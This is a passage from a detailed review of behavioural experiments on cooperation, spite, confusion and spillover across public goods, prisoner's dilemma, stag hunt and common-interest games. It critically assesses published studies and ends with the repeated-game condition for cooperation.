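| Chinese, common-interest game first | 3.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 |

The Japanese students deviated more from the selfish choice in the common-interest game than in the dilemma, while the Chinese students did the opposite. Both groups invested far more when investing was profitable, so neither ignored the incentives.

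Saijo and colleagues also classed each student as low or high in each game by the student's average, using cut-offs they admit are arbitrary (4 in the dilemma and 6 in the common-interest game). In the published data, 43% of the Japanese students were low in both games, compared with about a fifth of the Chinese. Nearly two fifths of the Chinese students were high in both, compared with 7% of the Japanese. Only about four of the 112 students were high in the dilemma and low in the common-interest game, the one combination that no fixed weight on the others' payoffs can explain. If mistakes in the two games had been unrelated, there would have been about eight such students, but the numbers are too small to prove much.

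Rivalry explains the Japanese results better than carelessness does. Careless play would have raised investment in the dilemma and lowered it in the common-interest game, but the Japanese students invested less than the Chinese students in both. They also showed no sign of learning that investing raised their earnings, since those who started with the common-interest game invested an average of 7.0 in the first round and 6.5 in the last. The opportunity to win by withholding wasn't obscure either, since more than half of the Shanghai students reported in a questionnaire after their sessions that they had noticed it but preferred to maximize their earnings.

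However, spite cost students very little in this experiment. The payoff tables converted each unit into 30 points in the dilemma but only 12 in the common-interest game. Investing all 10 units in the dilemma cost a student 90 points a round, while each member of a group that invested nothing would have earned 300. Withholding all 10 in the common-interest game cost 51 points, while each member of a group that invested everything would have earned 1,200. The reported Japanese earnings imply a rate of about a tenth of a yen per point, so a student could withhold everything for about 5 yen, or 4 US cents, a round. A student who had stopped paying attention lost just as little. The results may show that some people will pay a few cents to finish ahead, but we can't tell from them whether those people would pay more.

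Saijo and colleagues offer a regression as further evidence. Students generally invested more in the common-interest game after the others had invested more, but the Japanese students who invested 6 or less did not, which Saijo and colleagues interpret as a tendency to spite. I would put little weight on this result, because students are classified as low investors based on the same investment that the regression is meant to explain. The corresponding estimates for the Chinese students were slightly larger than the Japanese ones but too imprecise to be statistically significant, so the regression doesn't establish a difference between the countries.

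### Whether spite is general

Brunton, Hasan and Mestelman published a direct challenge in 2001, questioning in their title whether there was a dilemma at all. According to Saijo and colleagues, Brunton and colleagues used the same design and procedure with Canadian students and found no spiteful behaviour. Saijo and colleagues suggest that culture explains such differences, and that Western influence on young people in China since the economic reforms of 1979 may have made them less like young people in Japan. This explanation is hard to assess from one university in each country, particularly when the two sets of sessions were fifteen years apart.

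In *Voluntary Participation and Spite in Public Good Provision Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and Yamato (2000) addressed part of this problem by recruiting 100 students from two universities in Japan and two in the United States. They used a different game, in which two players first decided whether to take part in funding the public good. Anyone who opted out still benefited from whatever the partner invested. When a partner opted out, the Japanese students were more likely than the Americans to invest less than the amount that would have earned them the most, which also reduced the partner's earnings. The Japanese students were also more likely to take part in the later rounds. Differences between the countries were larger than differences between universities in the same country.

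These results support a national difference, though not quite Saijo and Nakamura's explanation for it, because reacting to a partner who has opted out is closer to reciprocity than to a general wish to rank first. But the national difference is not well established. Cason and colleagues themselves cite a comparison of Japan with three European countries that found no significant differences in public goods contributions, and a bargaining experiment in which Japanese participants rejected offers no more often than Americans did. Together, these experiments make it unlikely that people are generally motivated by spite in a common-interest game. They leave open why people who aren't spiteful would contribute less than everything, as many of the Chinese students did.

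### Imperfect play

In *Resistance to extreme strategies, rather than prosocial preferences, can explain human cooperation*, Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2010) modified the public goods game so that a selfish player would do best by contributing everything. Cooperation rose, but not to 100%, and participants still saw their group mates as competitors. Neither selfishness nor concern for others predicts incomplete cooperation here, since both favour full contribution in this version of the game. The researchers concluded that the simplest explanation was imperfect behaviour, caused by psychological drives that can prevent both complete defection and complete cooperation.

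If people resist extremes in both games, much of what looks like generosity in the dilemma is reluctance to give nothing. But an average below 100% in the common-interest game shows only that not everyone in the group was selfish or well disposed. A few players who wanted to beat the others would produce the same average in an otherwise selfish group, and the finding that people saw their group mates as competitors makes this explanation more plausible. A game whose selfish optimum lies in the middle of the range would be a better test, because resistance to extremes would not pull people away from it.

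Contributions also seem to level off before the return reaches 1. Van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues (2020), in *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions*, recruited 648 people in the United States through an online labour market and put them in groups of three, with new partners every round. Each person played at one of twelve returns between 0.367 and 0.833, all of which made the game a dilemma. Average contributions rose steeply up to a return of about 0.55 and hardly increased once the return passed 0.7, staying at around 63% of the endowment. The pattern was similar but weaker in the first round, before anyone could react to earlier partners.

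In a group of three, the weight on each partner's payoff that makes contributing worthwhile is 0.21 at m = 0.7 and 0.10 at m = 0.833. If each person had a fixed weight, the ceiling would mean that very few people had one between those two values. Reluctance to make extreme choices would also produce a ceiling. The steep rise at lower returns could reflect kindness or mistakes by selfish players. The selfish choice is zero throughout, and the benefit to others grows with the return, which gives kind players more reason to contribute. But the loss from a mistaken contribution also falls, from 0.63 per point at the lowest return to 0.17 at the highest, so careless selfish players might contribute more too.

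### Attempts to divide kindness from confusion

In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), James Andreoni tried to remove the reason for kindness without otherwise changing the game. He paid players in some groups by the rank of their earnings rather than the amount. This made the game zero-sum, because one player could move up only if another moved down, and contributing could not help the group. He treated the contributions that people still made as confusion, compared them with contributions under ordinary payment, and concluded that confusion and kindness each explained a substantial share of cooperation. Paying people by rank may also change how they think about the game, so Andreoni included a third condition in which people saw their rank but received ordinary payment.

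Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey (1997) instead varied how much a token was worth to its holder from round to round, so that the same person sometimes lost and sometimes gained by contributing. Neither generosity nor selfishness could explain keeping a token when contributing would have earned the person more, so these choices helped them estimate how often people made mistakes. They attributed contributions made at a personal loss largely to mistakes and to "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving regardless of how much it helps, and found little evidence that people responded to how much the others would gain. This design also compares opposed-interest and common-interest games, and Gavassa Pérez credits Palfrey and Prisbrey with pointing out that using both helps to distinguish between theories of why people contribute. The method still depends on spite being rare, because a spiteful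 player would also keep tokens when contributing would earn them more.

Replacing the other players with computers avoids this difficulty. A player's choice then affects nobody else's earnings, so a player who understands this has no reason to depart from the selfish choice out of kindness or spite. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, used this control with 616 people, mostly students, in Lausanne. Participants read standard instructions for groups of four with 20 units each and m = 0.4, and answered questions about them. The experimenters then told them that for one round their partners would be computers playing at random, and that their choice would have no financial consequences for other participants. Even so, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of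 the endowment.

The participants then played nine rounds in fixed groups of four people, with contributions starting at an average of about 47%. Playing with people instead of computers therefore raised contributions by only about six percentage points. Kindness might not explain all of that increase, since a selfish person in a fixed group may contribute early to encourage the others. On the other hand, everyone played with the computers first and received no feedback before playing with people, so some may just have repeated their earlier choice.

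Contributions usually decline when people play a dilemma repeatedly, and Burton-Chellew and Guérin designed the nine rounds to find out why. One explanation is that conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, start out hopeful and cut back when they discover that others are giving less. The other is that people start out confused and learn from experience that contributing loses them money. Most experiments show participants both their own earnings and the others' contributions, so either explanation could account for the decline. Burton-Chellew and Guérin showed some groups only one of these two kinds of information, some both and some neither.

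| What participants saw after each round | Groups | Average decline per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions declined nearly twice as fast in groups that saw both others' contributions and their own earnings as in groups that saw only others' contributions. Anyone who understands the rules can calculate their earnings from what everyone contributed, so this difference is hard to explain unless many people had not understood how contributing affected their earnings. Participants who had seen their earnings also improved the most when they played with computers again at the end.

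Burton-Chellew and Guérin also conclude that information about others had a small or negligible effect, but this conclusion is less certain. They estimate that this information made the decline 0.9 points per round faster than in groups that saw nothing. The difference was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.2 points. That is larger than the 1.7-point difference between groups that saw only their earnings and groups that saw only contributions. With 21 groups in the comparison condition, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

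At the end of the experiment, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether someone who wants to maximize their earnings in a single round should take account of what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, but only 25% of participants gave it, while 72% answered "yes" or "sometimes". The researchers suggest that many people mistake the game for something like a stag hunt. A selfish person who made that mistake would look like a conditional cooperator, and would behave the same way with computers as with people.

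Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked 568 of the participants what had motivated them. Just over half (54%) chose making as much money as possible for themselves, 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes, 12% chose helping the group even at their own expense, and 6% chose making more than others. Burton-Chellew and Guérin emphasize the selfish majority, but 40% said they cared about fairness or the group, which does not fit the purely selfish population of economic theory either. These are unpaid answers to a multiple-choice question, so none of these figures deserves much confidence.

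Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, made a similar case from 237 published public goods games. They concluded that learning from one's own earnings best explains how fast contributions fall. Contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points per round across those games.

### Replies in defence of social preferences

One objection to the confusion account is that the computer control is a different game. People may be misapplying habits of kindness towards other people to a computer, in which case their contributions are still evidence of how they treat people. Burton-Chellew and Guérin acknowledge that modified games may change behaviour in unknown ways, so they kept the rules of their nine-round game standard. The objection does little to explain why explicit information about earnings had such an effect, or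 why so few people could identify the selfish choice when asked.

A better reply is that when experimenters vary the return, conditional cooperators match others' contributions only when matching makes the group better off. If they matched because they believed it was profitable, or because they disliked unequal outcomes, they should also match when m is so low that contributions shrink the group's total. Their behavior suggests that they understand what their contributions do and are following a norm about when to help.

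Gavassa Pérez's experiment addresses the question by raising the return above 1. Participants had to answer every control question correctly before filling in their contribution tables for the two games, whereas the experimenters in Lausanne showed people the right answer after two failed attempts and let them continue. Gavassa Pérez also varied which game came first, gave no feedback until the end, and paid each pair for one randomly chosen task.

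In the dilemma, most people were either conditional cooperators or free riders. In the common-interest game, far fewer were conditional cooperators and a substantial number contributed unconditionally. Most of these unconditional contributors had been conditional cooperators in the dilemma, as Gavassa Pérez had predicted. If people were purely selfish, the unconditional contributors would instead have been the dilemma's free riders, choosing whatever earned them the most in each game. The result may be partly due to conditional cooperators being so common in dilemmas that they would form the majority of many groups we might pick out. But it is still evidence against treating full contribution in the common-interest game as a sign of selfishness.

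The result also counts against the idea that conditional cooperators think they are in a stag hunt. Someone who believed that about public goods games generally would match the partner in both games, but many of these people stopped matching when contributing became profitable for everyone. Confusion could still explain the result if people misread only the dilemma. That is conceivable, since at m = 1.2 a player can see that each token returns a profit, but it is harder to believe of people who have just answered all the control questions correctly.

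### Which motives predicted the choices

To find out why people contributed, Gavassa Pérez measured each participant's motives separately. He used an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, along with a set of games about reciprocity and a set in which one player divides money as they please. From the results he estimated motives such as each person's aversion to inequality, predicted what that person would do in the two public goods games, and compared the prediction with their actual choices.

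He tested two moral rules in the same way. Participants read about Person A and Person B and rated the morality of A's contribution from −50 to +50 for each of the 16 combinations of contributions in each game. "Blame avoidance" predicts that people will avoid what they rate as blameworthy, and "praise seeking" predicts that they will do what they rate as most praiseworthy. Under blame avoidance, someone who condemns giving less than the partner in the dilemma, but condemns any withholding in the common-interest game, would match the partner's contribution in the dilemma and give everything in the common-interest game.

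Blame avoidance, inequality aversion and concern for whoever has less best explained behaviour in both games. Praise seeking, reciprocity, concern for the total payoff and selfishness helped to explain choices only in the common-interest game. Spite was the worst explanation and did not help to explain choices in either game, even though a return as low as 1.2 should have given spiteful behaviour a fair chance of appearing. This result contrasts sharply with Saijo and Nakamura's conclusion.

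Selfishness explained nothing in the dilemma, even though many people were free riders. One possible reason is that someone with only a mild dislike of being ahead also gives nothing at m = 0.6, so a model of inequality aversion can account for both free riders and conditional cooperators. It is more surprising that inequality aversion succeeded in both games, because the usual version of the theory cannot explain someone who matches others in the dilemma and gives everything in the common-interest game. It presumably did well by predicting the behavior of people who matched in both.

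The test gave the moral rules an advantage over the other theories, because Gavassa Pérez derived each person's moral predictions from their judgments of the same games he was trying to predict, but derived the other theories' predictions, including those of inequality aversion, from different games. People may also have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices, or the reverse, although he varied which came first. Inequality aversion and concern for whoever has less did about as well as blame avoidance despite this disadvantage, which counts in their favour. The experiment appeared in a preliminary paper and as a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *From Morality to Rules to Choices* (Gavassa Pérez, 2022), so other researchers need to replicate the ranking of motives.

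The evidence for confusion is compatible with the evidence for social preferences if both are common, as Andreoni thought. The Lausanne results show that it is unsafe to treat an average contribution in a dilemma as a measure of kindness, particularly among people who have had no chance to learn. But Gavassa Pérez found that the same people changed their response to a partner in a way that neither selfishness nor a fixed misunderstanding predicts, so it is also unsafe to dismiss everything else as error. Burton-Chellew and Guérin used computerized partners only at m = 0.4, and Gavassa Pérez used only human partners. Asking people for the same schedules with computerized partners at both returns would give a direct estimate of error in each game, since nobody has a reason to be spiteful towards a computer that plays at random.

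## Whether people's cooperation carries over between games

"Transfer" between games can mean two things. People may be consistent, so that those who cooperate most in one game also tend to cooperate most in another. Or there may be spillover, meaning that playing one game changes how people play the next. Either can occur without the other, since someone could have a stable tendency to cooperate that earlier games don't affect, or be so easily swayed by each game that they have no stable tendency.

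Experimenters measure consistency by having the same people play several games, preferably without telling them any results until the end, so that they learn little from one game before playing the next. They measure spillover by having groups play different first games and comparing how the groups play the same second game.

### Why consistent people can seem inconsistent

A simple way to measure consistency is to correlate people's cooperation in one game with their cooperation in another. This works poorly when one game is a dilemma and the other is a common-interest game. If nobody is spiteful and nobody makes mistakes, everyone contributes everything in the common-interest game (m = 1.2). Contributions there don't vary, so we can't calculate a correlation, even though each person puts the same weight (a) on the partner's payoff in both games.

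Spiteful people withhold in both games, which would make contributions in the two games positively correlated. Careless selfish people would have the opposite effect, because their mistakes raise contributions in the opposed-interest game and lower them in the common-interest game. These effects could cancel, so the correlation could be near zero even if everyone had a fixed character. A more informative test is whether a single motive predicts each person's choices in both games, as Gavassa Pérez examined.

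Comparing two dilemmas is easier because generosity raises cooperation in both. Most of the evidence on consistency comes from comparisons of this kind.

### Consistency across dilemmas

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) introduced the term "cooperative phenotype" for a willingness, consistent across settings and over time, to give something up to help others. According to *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, the term covers correlated choices in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game and the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* reports that cooperation was stable across settings and over time among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States.

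The correlations between individual games can still be small. Claessens, Sibley and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology*, had 991 New Zealanders play eight games online for real money. Six of the games were largely the same as those used by Peysakhovich and colleagues. Participants answered a comprehension question about each game and learned their results only at the end. Most correlations between pairs of cooperative choices were between 0.08 and 0.29. Even at 0.29, people's ranks in one game explain only about 8% of the variation in their ranks in the other. One choice therefore poorly predicts a person's choice in another game, though people may be more consistent than these figures suggest, because a single choice is a noisy measure of character.

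Claessens and colleagues also included a stag hunt. Each of four players has 50 points and contributes either 30 or nothing. If all four contribute, the experimenters double the total and share it equally. Otherwise, the contributions are lost. A selfish player should contribute if they think the other three will more likely than not all contribute. When the researchers added this game to their analysis, the choices still fell along two separate dimensions, one for cooperation and one for punishment. They concluded that the cooperative tendency extends to games in which nobody can exploit anyone else.

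That conclusion extends somewhat beyond dilemmas, but choices in a stag hunt reflect optimism about what others will do as well as goodwill. The same optimism could also raise conditional cooperators' contributions in the public goods game. It can't explain giving in the dictator game, because the recipient has no choice to make.

This research includes no common-interest games, and the usual definition of cooperation would exclude them. Claessens and colleagues define cooperative behaviour as benefiting someone else at a personal cost. At m = 1.2 a contributor makes a profit, so contributing isn't cooperation by this definition. The evidence for a cooperative phenotype shows how consistent people are when helping leaves them worse off, but very little about what the same people do when they profit from it.

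Other researchers have asked whether people keep the same type, such as conditional cooperator or free rider, from one dilemma to another. *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation* (Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia, 2026) cites evidence from Eichenseer and Moser (2020) that types carry over between the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the 2026 study, 259 students at the University of Verona answered an online survey about a hypothetical prisoner's dilemma, then played one for money in the laboratory at least a week later. More than 70% kept the same type. Some agreement would arise by chance, since conditional cooperators are common, but the hypothetical game was also the best predictor of conditional cooperation among the many survey measures tested.

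Some students who had been conditional cooperators in the survey became free riders when the money was real. If each student had a fixed a, the difference in payoffs can't explain this change. In the survey, T, R, P and S were 35, 25, 10 and 0 euros, so cooperating with a cooperator required an a above 0.40. In the laboratory they were 19, 15, 6 and 0 euros, which lowered the threshold to 0.27. Anyone generous enough to cooperate with a cooperator in the survey should therefore have done so in the laboratory too.

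Fallucchi and colleagues found that students' answers to general questions about altruism and reciprocity predicted their type weakly or not at all. Students' choices in a nearly identical game predicted their type better. This is encouraging for predicting behaviour in one dilemma from behaviour in another, but it also suggests that predictions will be less reliable when the games differ more.

### Types across the four games

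*Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016) reports the broadest comparison, run at a games festival in Barcelona in December 2014. The 541 participants were visitors to the festival, and they made 8,366 choices in total. Each person played 13 to 18 rounds on a tablet, with a new anonymous partner and usually a new payoff table each time. R was always 10 and P was always 5, while T took whole values from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10. The resulting 121 payoff tables included harmony, stag hunt, snowdrift and prisoner's dilemma games, and some on the boundaries between them. The two actions appeared as colours, so nobody saw the words "cooperate" or "defect".

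The researchers calculated how often each person cooperated in each of the four games. They then used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar results, without any theory about what the groups should be. Five groups fitted the data best.

| Type | Share of people | Rule that fits the group | Harmony | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | Cooperate if R is above T | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
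| Pessimist | 21% | Cooperate if S is above P | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Envious | 30% | Cooperate if S is at least T | Cooperates only if S is at least T | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Trustful | 17% | Nearly always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Undefined | 12% | Cooperate about half the time | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Observed cooperation, all types | 100% | | 80% | 40% | 46% | 29% |

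The clusters are unlikely to be an artifact of the method. They disappeared when Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues shuffled the choices among people, and the same five remained when the researchers randomly left out up to 55% of the participants. The clusters did not differ significantly in age or gender.

Optimists and pessimists cooperate in different games, but they needn't differ in goodwill. A selfish player who is certain that the partner will cooperate compares only R with T, which is the optimist's rule, and one who is certain that the partner will defect compares only S with P, which is the pessimist's. About two fifths of the participants therefore played as selfish people with fixed expectations would. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues instead describe optimists as aiming for the best possible payoff and pessimists as avoiding the worst. Either way, ranking these people by how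 often they cooperated in stag hunts would measure their confidence or their attitude to risk.

The "trustful" label is less apt, because trust can't explain why a selfish person would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant. These players must have some goodwill or follow a rule that favours cooperation. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues acknowledge that the choices alone don't establish the motive.

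Envious players are the most important group for comparing opposed and common interests. They follow almost exactly the same rule as the pure rival described earlier. In the harmony game with T at 9 and S at 6, a player who defects gives up 1 point to lower the partner's payoff by 4, whatever the partner does. An envious player defects in this game but cooperates when T is 6 and S is 9.

If 30% of people really behave this way, defection in dilemmas will often come from a desire to win that persists even when cooperation would earn them more. But there is little evidence about individual players. Only 6 of the 25 harmony games had T above S, and each person made about 15 choices spread over 121 games, so players faced fewer than one of those six on average. The algorithm identified envious players mainly by their frequent defection in the other three types of game. As a group, they also tended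 to defect in harmony games with T above S, but we can't tell from the data how many would do so individually.

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues also found that cooperation in the whole population depended closely on the difference between S and T, which they take to suggest that people cared about finishing ahead. Selfish players could produce the same pattern. With R at 10 and P at 5, a selfish player who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect earns (S − T + 5)/2 more on average by cooperating than by defecting, which also depends only on S − T. Overall cooperation was 49%, so expecting even odds would have been reasonable. The two explanations differ in where people should switch from defecting to cooperating, which is at S = T if they want to finish ahead and at S = T − 5 if they are selfish.

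The rules in the table also help explain, roughly, why cooperation in harmony was only 80%. If everyone had followed their type's rule exactly, random choices by the undefined group would have lowered cooperation by about 6 percentage points, and envy would have lowered it by about 7. The remaining 7 points presumably come from occasional mistakes by the other types. On this estimate, spite accounted for at most about a third of the failure to cooperate.

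Spite also cost participants very little money. They earned one lottery ticket for every 40 points, and the prizes were four coupons worth €50 each, so a point was worth well under a cent on average. They had 40 seconds to make each choice. In Gavassa Pérez's experiment, by contrast, people had to pass control questions first, and spite explained none of the results. His common-interest game should have been more likely to reveal spite, because withholding required less of it (an a below −1/6) than defecting did in even the most favourable of the six harmony games (below −1/4). Haste and low stakes may therefore partly explain the high proportion of envious players in Barcelona.

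### Precedents in repeated games

Spillover between coordination games is well established. Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, review several examples. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) had groups choose numbers from 1 to 7, with higher pay for choosing close to the group's median, and found that the first round's median persisted in later rounds. Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta (2012) found that success in a median game influenced play in a second game whose payoffs depended on the group's lowest choice. Precedent helps in these games because people who want to match each other need a way to predict what the others will do.

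Knez and Camerer (2000) had groups play a coordination game and then a prisoner's dilemma. Groups that had coordinated on the efficient outcome cooperated more in the dilemma. Each game offered seven choices, and players knew how many times the dilemma would be repeated. If everyone in a group were selfish and reasoned the game through, they would all defect in every round, so the players must have carried over more than skill at coordinating.

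Duffy and Fehr tested whether precedents carry over between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma that differed only in T, which was 10 or 15 in the stag hunt and 25 or 30 in the dilemma. In both games, R was 20, P was 10 and S was 0. They put 140 University of Pittsburgh students in 14 groups of ten, and each student played with a new partner from the group every round. Each group played about 30 rounds of one game, about 30 of the other, and then returned to the first. After every round, a die roll decided whether the current sequence of rounds would continue, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

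The students adjusted almost immediately. In the three groups that began with the dilemma at T = 30, cooperation had fallen below 10% by the end of the first stage. When T dropped to 10, 90% cooperated in the next round, and cooperation averaged 99% over the stage. In the three groups that played these games in the opposite order, cooperation fell from 100% in the stag hunt to 40% in the first round of the dilemma, and averaged 7% over that stage.

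In the two pairs of games combined, 33% of students who had already played a stag hunt cooperated in the first round of the dilemma, compared with 50% of students who started with the dilemma. The difference was not statistically significant in either pair alone, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that successful coordination made people more willing to cooperate.

Cooperation in the stag hunt at T = 10 shouldn't have carried over to the dilemma, because even a selfish student cooperates in that stag hunt if they expect at least half of the others to. Seeing everyone cooperate there is no evidence that they would cooperate against their own interest. The students seem to have understood this. Among those who started with this stag hunt, the average student expected 88% of the others to cooperate in the first round, but only 49% when the game changed to the dilemma.

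Duffy and Fehr found two exceptions, both in groups playing the more similar games (T = 15 and T = 25). One group defected in the dilemma and then cooperated only 9% of the time in the stag hunt. The other failed to coordinate in the stag hunt and then defected in the dilemma. They interpret these cases as precedents for inefficient play carrying over, but neither is strong evidence. Two other groups cooperated almost as rarely as the first group in the same dilemma, 5% and 6% of the time, and then cooperated 78% and 91% of the time in the stag hunt. The group that failed first in the stag hunt cooperated 2% of the time in the dilemma, but the other groups in its condition cooperated only 3% to 8% of the time. Its precedent may have lowered cooperation in the first round, but made little difference after that. This group had also failed in the stag hunt without any precedent, so the first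 group could have failed there without one too.

In the same experiment, individuals' tendencies to cooperate carried over between games, though their groups' precedents did not. Students who had cooperated in their very first round were 26 to 28 percentage points more likely than others to cooperate in the first round after a stag hunt changed to a dilemma, even after Duffy and Fehr adjusted for what the students expected others to do. When a dilemma changed to a stag hunt, the difference was 15 to 18 points. How much students' partners had cooperated in the stag hunt did not predict whether the students cooperated when the dilemma began.

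Maggian and Spinola used a similar design to study gender, with the two prisoner's dilemmas described earlier. Players moved from the less competitive dilemma (R = 29) to the more competitive one (R = 20), or the reverse, and then back. In the first round after a move to the more competitive game, women were about 17 percentage points more likely than men to cooperate when the game appeared as an ordinary payoff table. Men and women did not differ significantly after a move in the other direction. Maggian and Spinola conclude that women are more likely than men to carry cooperation over into a competitive setting.

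However, a difference between men and women after a change of game is evidence of spillover only if it is larger than the difference without an earlier game. Among people who started with the more competitive dilemma, 61% of women and 49% of men cooperated in the first round. This 12-point gap was small enough to be chance, but it leaves little of the gap after a change of game for spillover to explain. Maggian and Spinola had pre-registered a comparison between people with and without the earlier experience. They compared men and women instead because they feared that unfamiliarity with the experiment would distort first-round play. That worry is reasonable, but comparing men and women doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier game. Both games are also dilemmas, so the result doesn't show whether behavior carries over from a game in which cooperating is in each player's own interest.

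The best available comparison for judging whether cooperation carries over is the order of play in the experiments by Saijo and colleagues. In Japan, students who started with the common-interest game invested slightly more in the dilemma than those who started with the dilemma. In China, they invested slightly less. In both countries, students who started with the dilemma invested over 1.5 units more in the common-interest game than those who played it first. If they had carried over a habit of withholding, they should have invested less. Practice with the payoff tables may have helped, or the return may have looked more attractive after a game in which investing lost money. With only four groups for each order in each country, these differences could easily be due to chance.

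### Thinking about a game without playing it out

Players in a repeated game learn how others behave, so the effect of the game's payoffs is hard to separate from the effect of the partners they happened to meet. *Games as frames* (Ockenfels and Schier, 2019) avoided this problem by giving players no feedback. It compared stag hunts with trust games, in which the first player can either end the game with 7 each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can share, so that both get 11, or take 14 and leave the first player with 4. Ockenfels and Schier expected the conflict of interest in trust games to make people warier in whatever they did next.

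In their first study, people played five stag hunts or five trust games and then predicted how often participants in an earlier experiment had cooperated. Those who had played stag hunts predicted 81% cooperation in a stag hunt, while those who had been first movers in trust games predicted 59%. For a trust game, the stag hunt players predicted that 67% of people would trust, and the first movers predicted 44%.

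The second study reversed the tasks, so people predicted others' behaviour in five games and then played one game themselves. After thinking about stag hunts, 74% cooperated in a stag hunt, compared with 45% after thinking about trust games. Among first movers in a trust game, 67% trusted the partner after thinking about stag hunts and 40% after thinking about trust games. The first study's effects on expectations were large enough to matter for such choices. In the second study's stag hunt, a selfish player should cooperate if the partner is more than 60% likely to, and the average predictions in the first study were 81% and 59%.

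Ockenfels and Schier checked whether people had simply learned something about the game they had already seen. Predictions were no more accurate when the game was the same in both parts, which counts against this explanation.

These effects are much larger than those Duffy and Fehr found, even though people weren't told how anyone had behaved. One possible reason is that Duffy and Fehr showed their students both payoff tables in advance and changed the table's colour when the game changed, which drew attention to the new incentives. Another is that Ockenfels and Schier compared people who had played stag hunts with people who had played trust games. Without a group that had played neither, we can't tell whether stag hunts made people more trusting or trust games made them less so.

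Neither study shows that playing one game changes choices in another, because people in the first study played games and then made predictions, while people in the second made predictions and then played. A stag hunt is also a coordination game, so the results may not hold for a common-interest game.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Playing one game could affect cooperation in the next through at least four mechanisms. People may form beliefs about how cooperative others are. They may develop a habit of choosing the cooperative action. The first game may lead them to see the next one as a joint effort or a contest. Or they may learn a strategy, such as "contributing pays", and keep using it where it no longer applies. Experimenters could help distinguish these mechanisms by removing feedback from the first game, telling the player what the partner has already chosen in the second, or replacing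 the second game's partner with a computer.

| Mechanism | No feedback in the first game | Partner's choice known in the second game | Computer partner in the second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about other people | Spillover mostly disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Habit | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Framing | Remains | Remains only if the frame changes goodwill as well as beliefs | Weakens |
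| Learned strategy | Mostly disappears | Remains | Remains |

In Ockenfels and Schier's trust game, 61% of second movers shared after thinking about stag hunts, compared with 37% after thinking about trust games. A second mover who shares gives up 3 so that the partner gains 7, which requires an a above 3/7. Second movers decided what to do if the first mover trusted them, so beliefs about the partner's choice can't explain the difference. Neither can a habit of action or a learned strategy, because these people had only made predictions up to that point and had seen no results. That leaves framing, which changed how much people were willing to give up for a partner.

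Peysakhovich and Rand (2015) found a second case that beliefs can't fully explain. Their participants first played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs that encouraged either cooperation or defection. Those who had experienced cooperation were then more generous in several one-shot games with strangers, including, as Ockenfels and Schier note, the dictator game. A dictator's partner makes no choice, so optimism about others gives no reason to share more. Habit and framing both remain possible explanations, since the participants had made many choices as well as seen the payoffs.

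If earlier games can change goodwill, studies that run two games in one session may make people look more consistent than they are, because the first game can influence choices in the second. Randomizing the order, as Claessens and colleagues did, prevents the same game from always coming first but doesn't remove this influence. Leaving a week or more between the games, as Fallucchi and colleagues did, is a better safeguard.

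Nobody in this literature has run the experiment that would show whether common-interest games change behaviour in dilemmas. In that experiment, some people would play the public goods game at m = 1.2, others would play it at m = 0.6, and a third group would do an unrelated task. Everyone would then play once at m = 0.6 with a new partner. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show which of the earlier games had the effect, and varying the feedback and the kind of partner would help to show why. A further round at m = 0.4, the test for habit described earlier, could distinguish a habit of contributing from increased goodwill.

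## Cooperation that pays when play is repeated

The goodwill thresholds worked out earlier assume that a choice affects only the current round. If the same two players will probably meet again, a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. A selfish player may then do better by cooperating, even though each round taken alone is still a prisoner's dilemma. Reputation among future partners and payments between the players can have the same effect. In all these cases cooperation may be incentive-compatible, meaning that even a player who cares only about its own payoff would choose it.

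### The chance of another round

Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that the same two players play again. Suppose also that the partner follows a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for good. A player who always cooperates with this partner earns R in every round, and since the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, its expected total is R/(1 − δ). A player who defects from the start earns T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

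R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T, R, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. At that value, play continues for one more round on average, so the 2 the player gains by defecting now equals the 2 it expects to lose later. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because the player faces the same comparison each time. In the public goods game at m = 0.6, where the corner payoffs are 48, 36, 30 and 18, the threshold is 2/3.

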